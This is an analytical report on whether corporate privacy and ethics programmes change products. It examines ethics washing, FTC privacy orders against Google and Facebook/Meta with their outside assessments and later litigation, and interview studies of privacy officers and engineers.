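Critics of company ethics programmes say a firm is "ethics washing" when it uses the language of ethics to avoid scrutiny and regulation. The technology policy researcher Ben Wagner warned in 2018 that ethics could become an escape from regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, accused the group of ethics washing in April 2019 after it softened the "red lines" in its draft guidelines. In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused technology companies of funding researchers and conferences to spread talk of "ethical" technology.

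*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) recounts Ochigame's argument and cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley. The ethnographers routinely heard people at events there describe ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away.

The charge that ethics is used to ward off law only partly fits Hong Kong. A regulator commissioned the framework, and within months Wong was arguing that the government should consider fines for breaking the privacy principles. The foundation's report is more open to criticism, because it argued that developing governance mechanisms to help organisations would be "more workable" than changing the legal definition of personal data to keep up with technology. It also pointed out that law lags behind technology, as with the EU's GDPR, which took six years from first draft to taking effect. That lag is a fair reason for companies to act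 before the law does, but it was also a reason for Hong Kong to start on its law sooner.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) accepts that companies misuse ethics but warns against dismissing moral philosophy because of it. Ethical reasoning does not commit anyone to self-regulation, and people can use it to compare self-regulation with law. In the insurance example, the argument that sick people should not pay more because of what their watches record could just as easily support a ban.

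Supporters of ethical review can also rightly point out that it covers things the law leaves out, such as anonymised data, harm to groups, and products lawmakers have not yet heard of. The fitness example shows why this matters. But a review with a wide scope can still have no effect on the product, depending partly on how much power the reviewers have.

### What ethics staff could and could not do

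The closest research on reviewers' power concerns AI ethics staff at technology companies, not users of the Hong Kong framework. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of these workers, found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. The workers had little formal authority in organisations that put products and their performance figures first, so they relied on personal influence. Pushing for changes often put them at high personal risk, possibly more so if they were from marginalised groups.

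In the insurer's case, this would mean the privacy officer could score the risk at 25 and still have to persuade the head of sales. She might succeed where a less persuasive officer would not. The study relies on workers' own accounts, and people who lose arguments at work may overstate the system's faults. It is still better evidence of how companies make decisions than a count of ethics committees.

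*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how product managers make ethical decisions about generative AI, disputes the view that they control most daily decisions about a product. Research that appeared alongside *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* treats them as gatekeepers with power that ethics staff lack. If product managers have less freedom than their colleagues suppose, giving them an assessment form will not do much unless senior managers are willing to accept a delay.

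Some trials have involved people outside the company. Data & Society tested algorithmic impact assessments with the city of San José, with a project involving Kwanele and Mozilla, and with a wellness company. Participants without technical expertise identified risks that a technical audit would have missed, such as users becoming dependent on a wellness chatbot. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* concluded that the findings had influence when backed by outside pressure, such as news coverage or a policy mandate. Without a commitment to act on the findings, the assessments risked "sliding into symbolism". The evidence comes from only three pilots, but the conclusion is notable because Data & Society was developing the method itself.

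Academic publishing offers a way to measure whether ethical review changes anything. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) traced papers that AI conferences had rejected and whose reviewers had flagged ethical concerns. The researchers read the full review histories of 25 cases and interviewed authors about what they had changed before resubmitting. The research itself appeared to have changed in 11 cases, and nothing had changed in eight. The researchers picked the cases to cover a range of outcomes, so these numbers are not success rates.

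In the other six cases, the researchers were doing what the reviewers wanted before anyone raised the concern. A company could likewise wrongly credit its own assessments with safeguards that its engineers had planned from the start.

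## What happened when the US made privacy programmes compulsory?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached consent orders with Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012. Each company had to run a privacy programme for 20 years and have an outside firm assess it every two years. Facebook's 2009 promises in Canada came with neither regular assessments nor the threat of a fine, so the American orders are a better test of whether compulsory programmes work.

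### The first orders

The FTC needed the orders because its ordinary powers over privacy were weak. The country had no general privacy law, so the agency relied on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Megan Gray, who was a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) that a company caught violating this ban almost never paid anything unless its customers had lost money. But a company that broke an existing order could be fined even if nobody proved that consumers had been harmed.

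The Google order followed complaints about Buzz, a social network the company had built into its email service. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* describes the earlier case against Facebook. The agency alleged that Facebook told users they could limit who saw their information while outside developers' apps could still get it, kept photos and videos accessible after people deleted their accounts, and made some private information public without warning. To settle, Facebook agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to get users' express consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed.

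Both companies also had to run a written "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address the privacy risks of new and existing products and to protect users' information. The safeguards had to suit the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data.

FTC officials expected a lot from the outside assessments. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said they would make companies "bake privacy in at every step". Jim Kohm of its enforcement division predicted that an assessment could take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2012 the FTC told a human rights group that the assessor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had adequately protected users' information throughout the two-year period.

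Gray pointed out that the orders required only a programme reasonably designed to "address" risks, not reasonable privacy protection itself. If the FTC thought a company had fallen short, it would have to prove that the programme was unreasonable without an agreed standard, and the Justice Department would normally take over the case.

### How Google's programme passed

PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms, assessed both companies. Gray boiled its assessment of Google down to seven points:

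1. Google has a written, comprehensive privacy programme.
2. Particular employees work on it.
3. Google has a process for assessing privacy risks and tries to reduce them.
4. It has procedures to deal with the risks it identifies.
5. It monitors whether the programme works.
6. It has contracts with outside firms that are capable of protecting privacy.
7. It adjusts the programme when its business changes.

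PwC confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some employees in privacy, offered users privacy settings and had a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue arose. This is output evidence. Google could have met all seven points while collecting far more data than it needed, because none of them covered what it did with people's data. Points three and four are nearly the same.

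The companies could choose the kind of assessment, and they picked an attestation, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a statement by the client's own managers. Suppose that the grocery chain with the location-tracking loyalty app were under an FTC order and did the same:

1. The chain's managers write the criteria for judging its privacy programme. One is that the chain assesses the risks of new products and acts on them.
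2. The managers sign a statement, called an assertion, that the chain met its criteria over the past two years.
3. The accounting firm looks for evidence that the assertion is true. It sees the risk assessment form, reads the one that the privacy officer signed for the app, and interviews the officer, who confirms that the chain uses the form.
4. The firm certifies that the chain's privacy controls worked effectively, judged by the chain's criteria.
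5. The chain sends the certificate to the FTC. The app still follows customers around all day.

Nobody in this example lies and the accounting firm does its job, but the firm never asks whether the app needs to track people, because the managers did not make that one of the criteria. In its opinion on Google, PwC likewise judged the company's controls against the privacy programme described in management's own assertion.

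Gray quoted a security expert who compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar. Another expert said that if a company required staff to use strong passwords, an assessor would check that the rule exists, whereas an auditor would test whether the system accepts a weak password. Hong Kong Broadband's computers did not enforce its password policy, a problem only the auditor would have found.

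Chris Hoofnagle of the University of California, Berkeley had made a similar criticism two years earlier, after studying assessments of Google and the camera maker TRENDnet. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, policymakers wrongly thought that assessments were as rigorous as formal audits, which let both the FTC and the companies present them as an effective tool. Hoofnagle also noted that assessments had become lucrative for accounting and security firms. A firm that wants a client to hire it again in two years has some reason to be lenient.

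### What the assessments left out

The accounting profession already had a detailed standard for privacy programmes, with examples of suitable safeguards. Google and Facebook used their own shorter lists instead, and the orders allowed this. Gray identified several things that the assessors apparently did not examine:

- **Where the data went.** The assessments contained no map of how personal data moved through the company and out to others, which is usually the central part of a privacy audit.
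- **Whether users understood.** PwC confirmed that privacy notices existed, but not that people knew what they were agreeing to.
- **Other promises.** Executives often made public statements about privacy, and the assessors seem to have looked only at the official policy.
- **Known violations.** Google's first assessment covered the period in which it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser, conduct for which it agreed in 2012 to pay the FTC $22.5 million. The public version does not mention the case.

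The assessment of Google was also very general. One report covered everything the company did, including search, email and YouTube, when it had 30,000 employees. The public version was 22 pages long, and the report sorted all user data into three categories. A later report left out Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it.

Gray worked from copies that the FTC had heavily redacted, and called the paper a work in progress. The full reports may include some of the missing material, possibly the Safari case. But the seven points and the certification wording were visible, and they are enough to support the main criticism.

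The FTC could have investigated the companies itself instead of relying on the assessments, because its orders made them keep any documents that cast doubt on their compliance and answer its questions within ten days. But the agency was small for the number of companies it supervised, and the outside assessors were meant to save its staff that work. Facebook had to send in its later assessments only if the agency asked.

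An assessment could also protect the company. In 2015 Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from an FTC case against the identity protection firm LifeLock, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. She was outvoted, but the clean assessment had persuaded one of the commissioners who decided whether to sue. Facebook later made a similar argument in Canada about the privacy commissioner's approval in 2010.

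### PwC's two verdicts on Facebook

In 2017 PwC reported that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. Yet Facebook had known since December 2015 about the misuse of data from the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report in 2018 through a freedom of information request.

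It is not clear whether anyone told PwC. If Facebook did not, the assessment depended on the company volunteering bad news about itself. If PwC knew, it evidently did not think the case changed its conclusion. Either way, an assessor who tested how Facebook supervised outside apps should have had concerns without hearing of this case. Gray cites a Facebook insider who said he had tried and failed in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use their contractual right to audit developers.

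PwC's next report, in 2019, covered the two years to February 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC could not finish the assessment, but wrote that if it had, it would have found that the controls were not operating with sufficient effectiveness. Facebook had not properly authorised developers or vetted new products, its privacy training was deficient, and it lacked an adequate procedure for handling privacy incidents, such as misuse of data by outside firms.

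PwC probably gave a much less favourable opinion in 2019 than in 2017 because it looked harder, not because Facebook's privacy controls had become ineffective. Facebook was tightening developers' access to data during those two years. While PwC was preparing the 2019 report, the FTC was investigating whether Facebook had broken its order, and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. PwC had also been criticised for its 2017 report. It had the same client and was working under the same order, but a mistake could now embarrass it. Attestation had made it easy for PwC to approve of Facebook, though it did not force PwC to do so.

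### $5 billion and a stricter order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the 2012 order. The government alleged that Facebook had misled users about how far they could control their data and what data outside developers could get, and had failed to run a reasonable privacy programme. It had also asked for users' phone numbers for a security feature without telling them it would use the numbers for advertising.

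Hoofnagle argued in 2016 that a fine would have to reach nine figures to change a dominant platform's behaviour. Facebook's fine reached ten figures but was still less than a month's revenue, since the company took in $16.9 billion that quarter.

The FTC's two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it did not go far enough. Privacy groups and members of Congress from both parties agreed, and some critics complained that it would create a "paper trail" without touching the company's business model. Their complaint was partly right, because the new order did require a lot more documents. But some of the new duties applied to particular products and had deadlines, which made them easier to enforce than a duty to "address" risks. From April 2020, the FTC's new order required Facebook to:

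- review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and record what it decided to do about them;
- supervise outside apps more closely and act against developers who broke its rules;
- assess privacy risks across the whole company every year, and within 30 days of a serious incident;
- report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users;
- delete or anonymise information within 120 days after a user deleted it.

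A new privacy committee of the board would oversee management. Facebook still chose its assessor, subject to approval by the FTC and the Justice Department. But the assessor now had to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions, a change that directly addressed the problem of circular assessments.

The settlement left out some of Gray's other proposals. Gray had suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessor, bill the company, and publish assessments in full. The FTC had used stricter arrangements elsewhere. Its order against Herbalife, a direct-selling company, let the agency object to the auditor's work plan and dismiss the auditor.

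### What the new assessor found

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to 22 April 2021 and was far more critical than PwC's in 2017. Protiviti said that the main foundations of an effective programme were in place, but found enough "gaps and weaknesses" to conclude that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC's preliminary findings on the assessor's report run to more than a thousand numbered paragraphs.

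Readers cannot judge how serious the gaps were, because the public version blacks out nearly all the detail. The headings show gaps in risk assessments, product reviews, incident handling, data deletion, staff training and the oversight of outside companies that received users' data, among other areas. The FTC considered the oversight gaps especially significant, since the same problem had led to its previous case.

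In May 2023, almost two years after receiving the report, the FTC proposed to tighten the order without Meta's agreement. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* describes the proposal as a response to an extremely rare situation, because it was the third time the agency had needed to act on the company's handling of data. The new terms would have stopped Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18, and from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps.

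That second term would have let an outside assessor hold up a product, which none of the programmes described so far had done. The term was also poorly targeted, since a serious enough weakness in staff training could have delayed a harmless change to a photo tool.

The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users in two ways. Meta had announced in April 2018 that apps would lose access to a person's data if that person had not used them for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data until June 2020. Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13, was supposed to connect children only with contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. The Messenger Kids errors all ended before the 2020 order took effect, and the 90-day fault ended about two months after. The case that the new programme was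 failing therefore depended mainly on Protiviti's report.

### Meta's reply

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* called the proposal "a political stunt". Meta pointed out that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year order, and quoted the assessor as calling the programme "appropriately comprehensive". It said it had found and fixed the coding errors itself and reported them to the FTC. It was working through the assessor's findings, and expected the second assessment, whose period had just ended, to show substantial progress.

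That was a forecast about a report the assessor had not yet delivered, so it does not show that the second assessment went well. The rest of Meta's evidence was about effort. Meta expected to have spent more than $5 billion on its privacy programme by the end of 2023. The assessor had already put more than 200,000 hours into the second assessment, and each month Meta was reviewing an average of 1,200 products and features before launch. Some of these reviews presumably led to changes, but Meta gave no figure for how many, so the number of reviews does not show how much the programme changed its products.

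In its formal answer to the FTC, Meta (2024) argued, reasonably, that a programme can have gaps and still be effective. Any thorough examiner will find faults in a programme of that size, and if the regulator punishes a company for what an honest assessor finds, the company has a reason to want a less honest one. PwC's clean report on Facebook in 2017 did not show that the company's privacy was better then than in 2021, when Protiviti's report was critical.

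But a company also has little reason to fix faults if reporting them leads to nothing. Gray described a middle course, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a separate US agency, took in a 2016 order on data security. The order was based on the assumption that a good audit would find problems. It required the company to send the bureau the audit report and a plan for fixing the problems, and the bureau had to approve the plan.

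### Who can change the order?

Meta asked a federal court to stop the FTC from changing the 2020 privacy terms, and by late 2026 the dispute about who had authority over them had been going on for more than three years. Judge Timothy Kelly had approved the $5 billion settlement, but the FTC had then issued the detailed terms as its own administrative order. The agency said it could therefore change them itself, and Meta could appeal afterwards. Meta said the terms were part of a court-approved bargain.

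Kelly first decided that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's proceeding. GigaLaw's *Judge Says Meta Can't Delay FTC from Reopening Probe of Privacy Failures* reports that the D.C. Circuit then refused to hold up the FTC while Meta pursued its challenge. But in May 2025 the D.C. Circuit reversed Kelly's decision in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*. The judges concluded that the privacy terms, which the parties had attached to the district court's order, were part of that order, so Kelly had jurisdiction and had to consider Meta's arguments. They did not rule on whether the FTC could tighten the terms.

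The government continued the case after the change of administration, asking Kelly in April 2026 to reject Meta's renewed attempt to block the FTC (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). At a hearing in November, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only the court had authority over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). So more than five years after Protiviti reported the gaps, the FTC had not been able to put its stricter terms into force.

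### What the New Mexico jury decided

Meta lost a much larger privacy case in state court that autumn. On 25 September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Facebook had deceived the people of New Mexico, and on 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, five times the federal penalty of 2019. The jury did not judge Meta's privacy programme or decide whether Meta had broken an FTC order.

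New Mexico brought the case in 2021 under its consumer protection law, over what Facebook had told the public. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its executives wilfully deceptive. Nine concerned Facebook's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and others concerned its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation, so the verdict covers more than privacy. The case is separate from New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, which led to judgments of $942 million earlier in the year.

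The total is so large because of how the jury counted violations. For each of 11 statements that appeared in major news outlets, it counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population. For each of 15 statements made through Facebook's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of how many people in the state used Facebook in 2020. That makes 43,899,720 violations, and the judge's award works out at about $570 for each, compared with a legal maximum of $5,000.

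Many of the deceptive statements, including those about the Cambridge Analytica scandal that broke in 2018, date from years when an FTC order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports that the jury found Facebook had misled people about the investigations of app developers it promised to reassure users after the scandal. The verdict is therefore evidence that the compulsory privacy programme under the first order did not stop Facebook from misleading the public about privacy. It provides almost no evidence about how the programme has worked since 2020.

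Meta is appealing, and it may get the number of violations or the penalty reduced. Its lawyers argued that the state had not proved that anyone in New Mexico was harmed, and that Meta should pay at most $3.4 billion (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Most other states had given up their Cambridge Analytica claims in August for about $459 million in total, as part of a settlement over children's safety. If the award survives, New Mexico will have won more than 50 times that combined amount by going to trial. But Meta's shares rose 2% after the ruling, so investors apparently did not expect it to hurt the company much.

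### Was the second order better than the first?

The clearest improvement was in the outside assessments. In 2017 PwC certified a programme that had serious faults, whereas in 2021 Protiviti reported faults within months of the new programme's start. New rules targeting the assessor's reliance on managers' assertions probably contributed. But PwC had already become critical in 2019, under the old rules, while the FTC was investigating. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from scrutiny after a scandal, and that scrutiny could fade well before the order ends.

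Meta's reporting of its own errors is weaker evidence. It told the FTC about the 90-day fault in 2020, which suggests the programme was working, but it had also disclosed the Messenger Kids errors in 2019, before the new order began. The 90-day fault lasted more than two years before Meta fixed it.

There is little evidence on whether Meta now treats people's data better. The company faced stricter duties and spent billions of dollars on them, which probably changed at least one product. But the assessor found problems in Meta's oversight of outside companies, the area behind both of the FTC's earlier cases, and the public does not know whether Meta has since fixed them. Google's record is even harder to judge, because Gray's evidence covers the quality of the assessments and not what Google did with data afterwards.

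Better evidence should exist in Meta's own records. The 2020 order requires the company to record how it decided to reduce the risks of each new or modified product. The FTC could take a random sample of these records, compare the designs before and after review, and publish how many changed, without revealing trade secrets. Meta does about 1,200 reviews a month, but a sample of a few hundred would show whether they usually change products or usually approve them as they are.

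## What did researchers find inside companies with privacy programmes?

Companies rarely let outsiders see their product reviews, so researchers studying whether privacy programmes change products have mostly interviewed employees. Two bodies of this research reached very different conclusions. One, based mainly on interviews with privacy officers, found that some had real influence over their companies, while the other, based mainly on interviews with engineers, found that many had never dealt with a privacy officer.

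### What the privacy officers said

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies. Few of them paid any attention to privacy, and some ignored their own policies. The next sustained study was *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), for which Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. Ari Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) puts the number of officers at nine. The officers said the law was only a minimum. They described themselves as "stewards" of other people's data and spoke of keeping customers' trust.

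Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the project to Europe. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) added interviews and questionnaires from France, Germany and Spain, and their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) added the United Kingdom. By then they had done more than 100 interviews, they told the law professor Daniel Solove. Besides privacy officers, they had talked to regulators and to engineers at the same companies.

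Privacy officers were strongest in the United States and Germany. At the leading firms there, they were senior and had access to the board, and employees trained in privacy worked in the units that built products. British officers came from lower levels of management. In France, regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, which left company officers with little to interpret. Spanish officers mostly handled compliance and relations with the government, and had much less contact with the business. Bamberger and Mulligan called the approach they heard about in France and Spain "check-the-box". The ranking surprised them because people had long considered the US a laggard on privacy.

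The researchers' explanation for the officers' influence starts with the FTC. Its standards were open-ended, so companies could not satisfy them by completing a fixed list of tasks, and it kept bringing cases. Some of the American officers owed their jobs to FTC action against their employers. State laws also forced companies to disclose data breaches, which turned security failures into bad publicity, and campaigners and journalists were paying more attention to privacy. Privacy managers had also organised themselves into a profession and were learning from each other. The officers' influence therefore rested partly on fear, since executives would listen to an officer who could point to a rival's settlement or a week of hostile headlines.

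The researchers picked privacy leaders, so the study shows what a strong privacy office looked like but provides little evidence about the average company. The comparison between countries is more reliable, since they looked for leaders in all five. But the officers were describing their own work, and a French officer might call a routine "compliance" when an American would call it "strategy".

Bamberger and Mulligan gave one example of a changed decision. In 2004 Yahoo disclosed the identity of Shi Tao, a dissident journalist, to the Chinese government, which imprisoned him. At a congressional hearing afterwards, Yahoo's leaders were called moral "pygmies". Several years later, when the US National Security Agency demanded customer information, Yahoo fought the demand in a secret court. The law on paper had not changed in between, but the company had given its privacy staff more power and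 money and started a human rights programme.

This is evidence about outcomes, which is very rare in the literature, but it covers only one company. The two demands came from different governments under different legal systems, and Yahoo's leaders would have remembered the hearing even without a privacy team. Resisting a government also differs from giving up profitable data, which is what the privacy officer at the grocery chain with the location-tracking app would be asking her employer to do.

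### What the engineers said

Waldman, a law professor who also trained as a sociologist, accepted that the officers were sincere but noted that they don't design anything. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and web designers. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) reports on those who had worked in high technology, from Google and Facebook to start-ups, and on 14 lawyers at private firms. Existing interviewees recruited about a third of the participants, and Waldman found others by approaching people at technology conferences.

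Their picture of privacy was much narrower than the officers':

- Nine technologists explicitly equated privacy with encryption, and others talked about it as a matter of security. Many of the rest thought it meant telling users what happens to their data.
- Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company. One had watched a five-minute video.
- Fifteen found it hard in practice to consider what users needed. One said there was "no possible way" to do so, because there is no single user.
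- Several had never met anyone from the privacy team. Another knew that a privacy contact existed "but I never heard from him".

Privacy also competed with engineers' other work. A programmer who had worked at start-ups and larger companies said he or she had "a thousand things to do", and privacy "wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done". When a privacy question did come up, the engineers usually settled it themselves. Their team leaders, and the people those leaders reported to, were also engineers.

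The lawyers could have filled the gap, because many of them recognised subtle privacy problems in new technology, particularly in retail clients' plans to link loyalty programmes with facial and other biometric tracking. But they waited for clients to raise the subject. "Unless someone raises the issue to me, there's nothing I can do," one said. Another lawyer wrote privacy policies for the FTC to read, reasoning that nobody else did.

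Waldman cautioned that the sample did not represent all engineers or all lawyers. Most interviewees were anonymous, and some were former employees, who may have been freer to talk or more inclined to complain. An engineer may also not know about a conversation between the privacy officer and the head of the product team. But an engineer's statement that "I never met them" is fairly reliable, and it is hard to reconcile with a programme that claims to build privacy into every design.

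### How a rule turns into paperwork

Waldman's explanation borrows a theory from Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society who studied American workplace discrimination. Edelman argued that inequality persisted fifty years after the Civil Rights Act partly because of how employers and judges responded to its vague ban on discrimination. Employers wrote policies, hired diversity officers and set up complaint procedures. Judges at first mentioned these measures in their rulings, then treated them as evidence about whether discrimination had occurred, and in some cases came to treat their existence alone as enough to clear the employer. A company could therefore improve its chances in court without hiring or promoting anyone differently.

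Edelman's name for the process is "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to control end up shaping what it means. The result is symbolic compliance, which is policies, training and paperwork that look like obedience to the law but leave the regulated conduct unchanged. Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way, in roughly four steps:

1. **The law is vague, or it asks for a procedure.** The EU's GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default" without explaining what a designer must do. The FTC demands "adequate" notice and has never defined it, and by its own count it averaged only about ten privacy cases a year from which companies could learn. Other duties, such as keeping records and assessing risky projects, ask for documents.
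2. **Professionals translate the law into a risk to the company.** Data minimisation, for example, exists to protect people from the misuse of data they never needed to hand over. Industry training presents it as a way of reducing the company's own exposure to fines and lawsuits. A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many privacy risk programmes dealt mostly with "organizational risks".
3. **The company builds structures to manage that risk.** These include checklists, templates, training and sign-off forms. They spread quickly, because professionals swap them at conferences and vendors such as Nymity sell them.
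4. **Regulators, courts and the public accept the structures as proof.** In surveys, more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share customers' information, although a privacy policy often announces that it does.

Some scholars worry less about the first step. Margot Kaminski argues that vague terms in the GDPR become clear once lawyers read them with the regulators' guidance, and that the system is meant to work this way. Waldman replies that guidance and court rulings arrive late, after companies have settled into their own interpretation. He concedes that the second step has benefits. A possible fine of 4% of global revenue gets privacy onto the board's agenda, and talking about fines may get a privacy officer a budget that talking about dignity would not.

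The best-documented example is Google. Nobody in these interviews followed a named product from start to finish, but former employees described how a design got approved between about 2010 and 2016. Put together with the FTC's order, their accounts look like this:

1. The FTC's 2011 order required a privacy programme but did not specify what data a new product could collect.
2. Inside the company, one engineer recalled, the message was not to let another FTC case or another serious hack happen. Users who felt safe would go on sharing data, and Google could go on selling advertising.
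3. Engineers designed the product. Google was supposed to have privacy staff in the design teams, but former employees described a privacy team that was generally cut off from design work.
4. Once the design was ready, the engineers had to clear it with privacy, legal and marketing. The privacy team wanted to know whether anyone could hack the product, and the answer was no.
5. A manager passed on the result, which was that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".
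6. The outside assessor approved the programme, relying largely on Google's own answers.

In these accounts, nobody asks whether the product needed the data.

However, a few people's memories of one company are limited evidence. We don't know what the designs were, so some reviews may have changed nothing because no changes were needed. The 2020 article adds little independent support on this point, since its quotations about Google's reviews come from the same interviews as the 2018 article.

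Waldman acknowledges that the fourth step, in which regulators accept programmes as proof of compliance, is the least complete. Regulators have sometimes accepted them, as Canada's privacy commissioner largely did with Facebook in 2010. But the Canadian and American regulators stopped deferring to Facebook's documentation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The theory may describe periods without a major scandal better than the years after one.

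### Inside the design meetings

Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, including reviews of companies' internal procedures and some direct observation of design processes, which is better evidence of how people work than interviews alone. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed the book for the online journal Jotwell, counts 125 interviews and calls it a "respectful corrective" to the more optimistic conclusions of Bamberger and Mulligan.

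*Plus ça change*, another review, by Cofone and Lalande, describes Waldman's finding that companies kept privacy staff and in-house lawyers out of much of product development, sometimes because colleagues thought they lacked technical skill and sometimes because they might slow things down. Engineers wanted targets they could turn into code, such as encryption, so questions like "would customers be surprised by this?" tended to be dropped. One product manager said privacy was important at the company but had "no idea what it means" beyond keeping everything secure.

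The book also explains how privacy staff who care can end up changing little. Ohm describes an "access trap", in which employees limit their objections because those who object to everything stop getting invited to meetings. In the grocery chain, the privacy officer might let the location tracking through so that she is still consulted when the insurer asks for pharmacy data. That could be sensible, but if she makes the same choice every time, she will keep being invited to meetings without changing the products.

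Waldman concludes from this that technology companies have created an environment in which all work serves the company's "antiprivacy goals", whatever the workers intend. I doubt the evidence supports a claim that broad. The book lists exceptions, such as the Signal messaging app and Apple's warnings about location tracking. And if a sincere, busy privacy team counts as a sign that the system has absorbed its critics, it is hard to say what a company could show that would count against the theory. A record of products that the team had stopped or changed would be a fair test. Cofone and Lalande criticise the book for never defining the limits of the "information industry", so readers can't tell how far its lessons apply.

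No study published between 2023 and 2026 appears to have followed product decisions from first draft to launch and recorded what privacy review changed. Newer research on privacy engineers and on companies that sell compliance software relies mainly on interviews and visits to industry conferences.

### What companies say about their own programmes

The largest collection of accounts from people who run privacy programmes comes from CIPL, the law firm think tank. In June 2020 it published 46 case studies from 17 organisations, including Google, Twitter, Mastercard, Boeing, Novartis, Vodafone and Erasmus University Rotterdam. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth (2020), participants said that accountability had reduced the number and cost of data breaches, shortened sales delays and made their operations more efficient. They described it as a continuing change in how the organisation works, rather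 than a box to tick once.

The participants reported these things about themselves. Organisations that were proud of their practices were the most likely to join, and CIPL sorted those practices under its own framework, which participants then called "ideal". The claim about breaches is the most interesting because it concerns an outcome. Even if it is right, fewer breaches would show better security, which is the one part of privacy that Waldman's engineers already took seriously, but not that anyone had collected less data.

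The participants included Google, whose former staff told Waldman about the boxes, and Twitter, which had signed an FTC consent order in 2011. Either company could have improved by 2020, or could have had some excellent practices alongside poor ones, since 46 examples of good practice don't rule out bad practice elsewhere. More than ten years after the Galway project, Bojana Bellamy, CIPL's president, conceded that until then there had been no "consistent evidence of what data privacy accountability means in practice".

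Practitioners' argument for these programmes is stronger than their case studies. Officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that privacy staff inside a business unit could spot problems early and fix them during design. If that works, the final formal review will seldom stop anything, because staff will already have dropped the bad ideas. An engineer who sees every design approved might wrongly conclude that the review is a formality. Checklists can also help. A senior privacy manager told Waldman that they helped staff to simplify their responsibilities and make sure they were following the rules, and a busy programmer will probably follow a short list more reliably than a principle.

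Early intervention depends on privacy staff working with engineers, but many of the engineers in Waldman's study had never met any. The argument for early intervention could still hold at companies that did put privacy staff among their engineers.

### How both could be right

Suppose the grocery chain has a respected chief privacy officer who briefs the board and has appointed a privacy contact in every department. The contact for the app team also runs its budget and has never been to a design meeting. The chief privacy officer would honestly tell a researcher about a network of trained people throughout the business, while the programmer building the location feature would just as honestly tell another researcher that nobody ever mentioned privacy.

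The two projects mostly interviewed people at different levels. Bamberger and Mulligan also interviewed engineers, but only at firms chosen for their outstanding privacy officers. Waldman interviewed engineers wherever he could find them, including at start-ups with little or no privacy staff. His 2018 article covered only high-technology companies, whose business is often data itself. A manufacturer that holds data mainly on its employees and customers has less to lose by listening to its privacy officer.

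Timing may also explain a little of the difference. The American officers gave their interviews before 2011, and Waldman did most of his work between 2016 and about 2020. Companies may have become more dependent on data by then, or privacy offices may have settled into routine after an energetic start. But the Google accounts go back to about 2010, so the two periods overlap, and I give this explanation less weight than the choice of interviewees.

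The researchers also defined success differently. Bamberger and Mulligan looked at how much status, money and access the privacy function had, and whether companies treated privacy as a strategic question. Waldman looked for signs of privacy in the products and cited some serious failures, such as the first version of Pokémon Go, which took full access to players' Google accounts, including their email. Its developers later called this a mistake. A company can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Neither project compared a sample of products before and after review.

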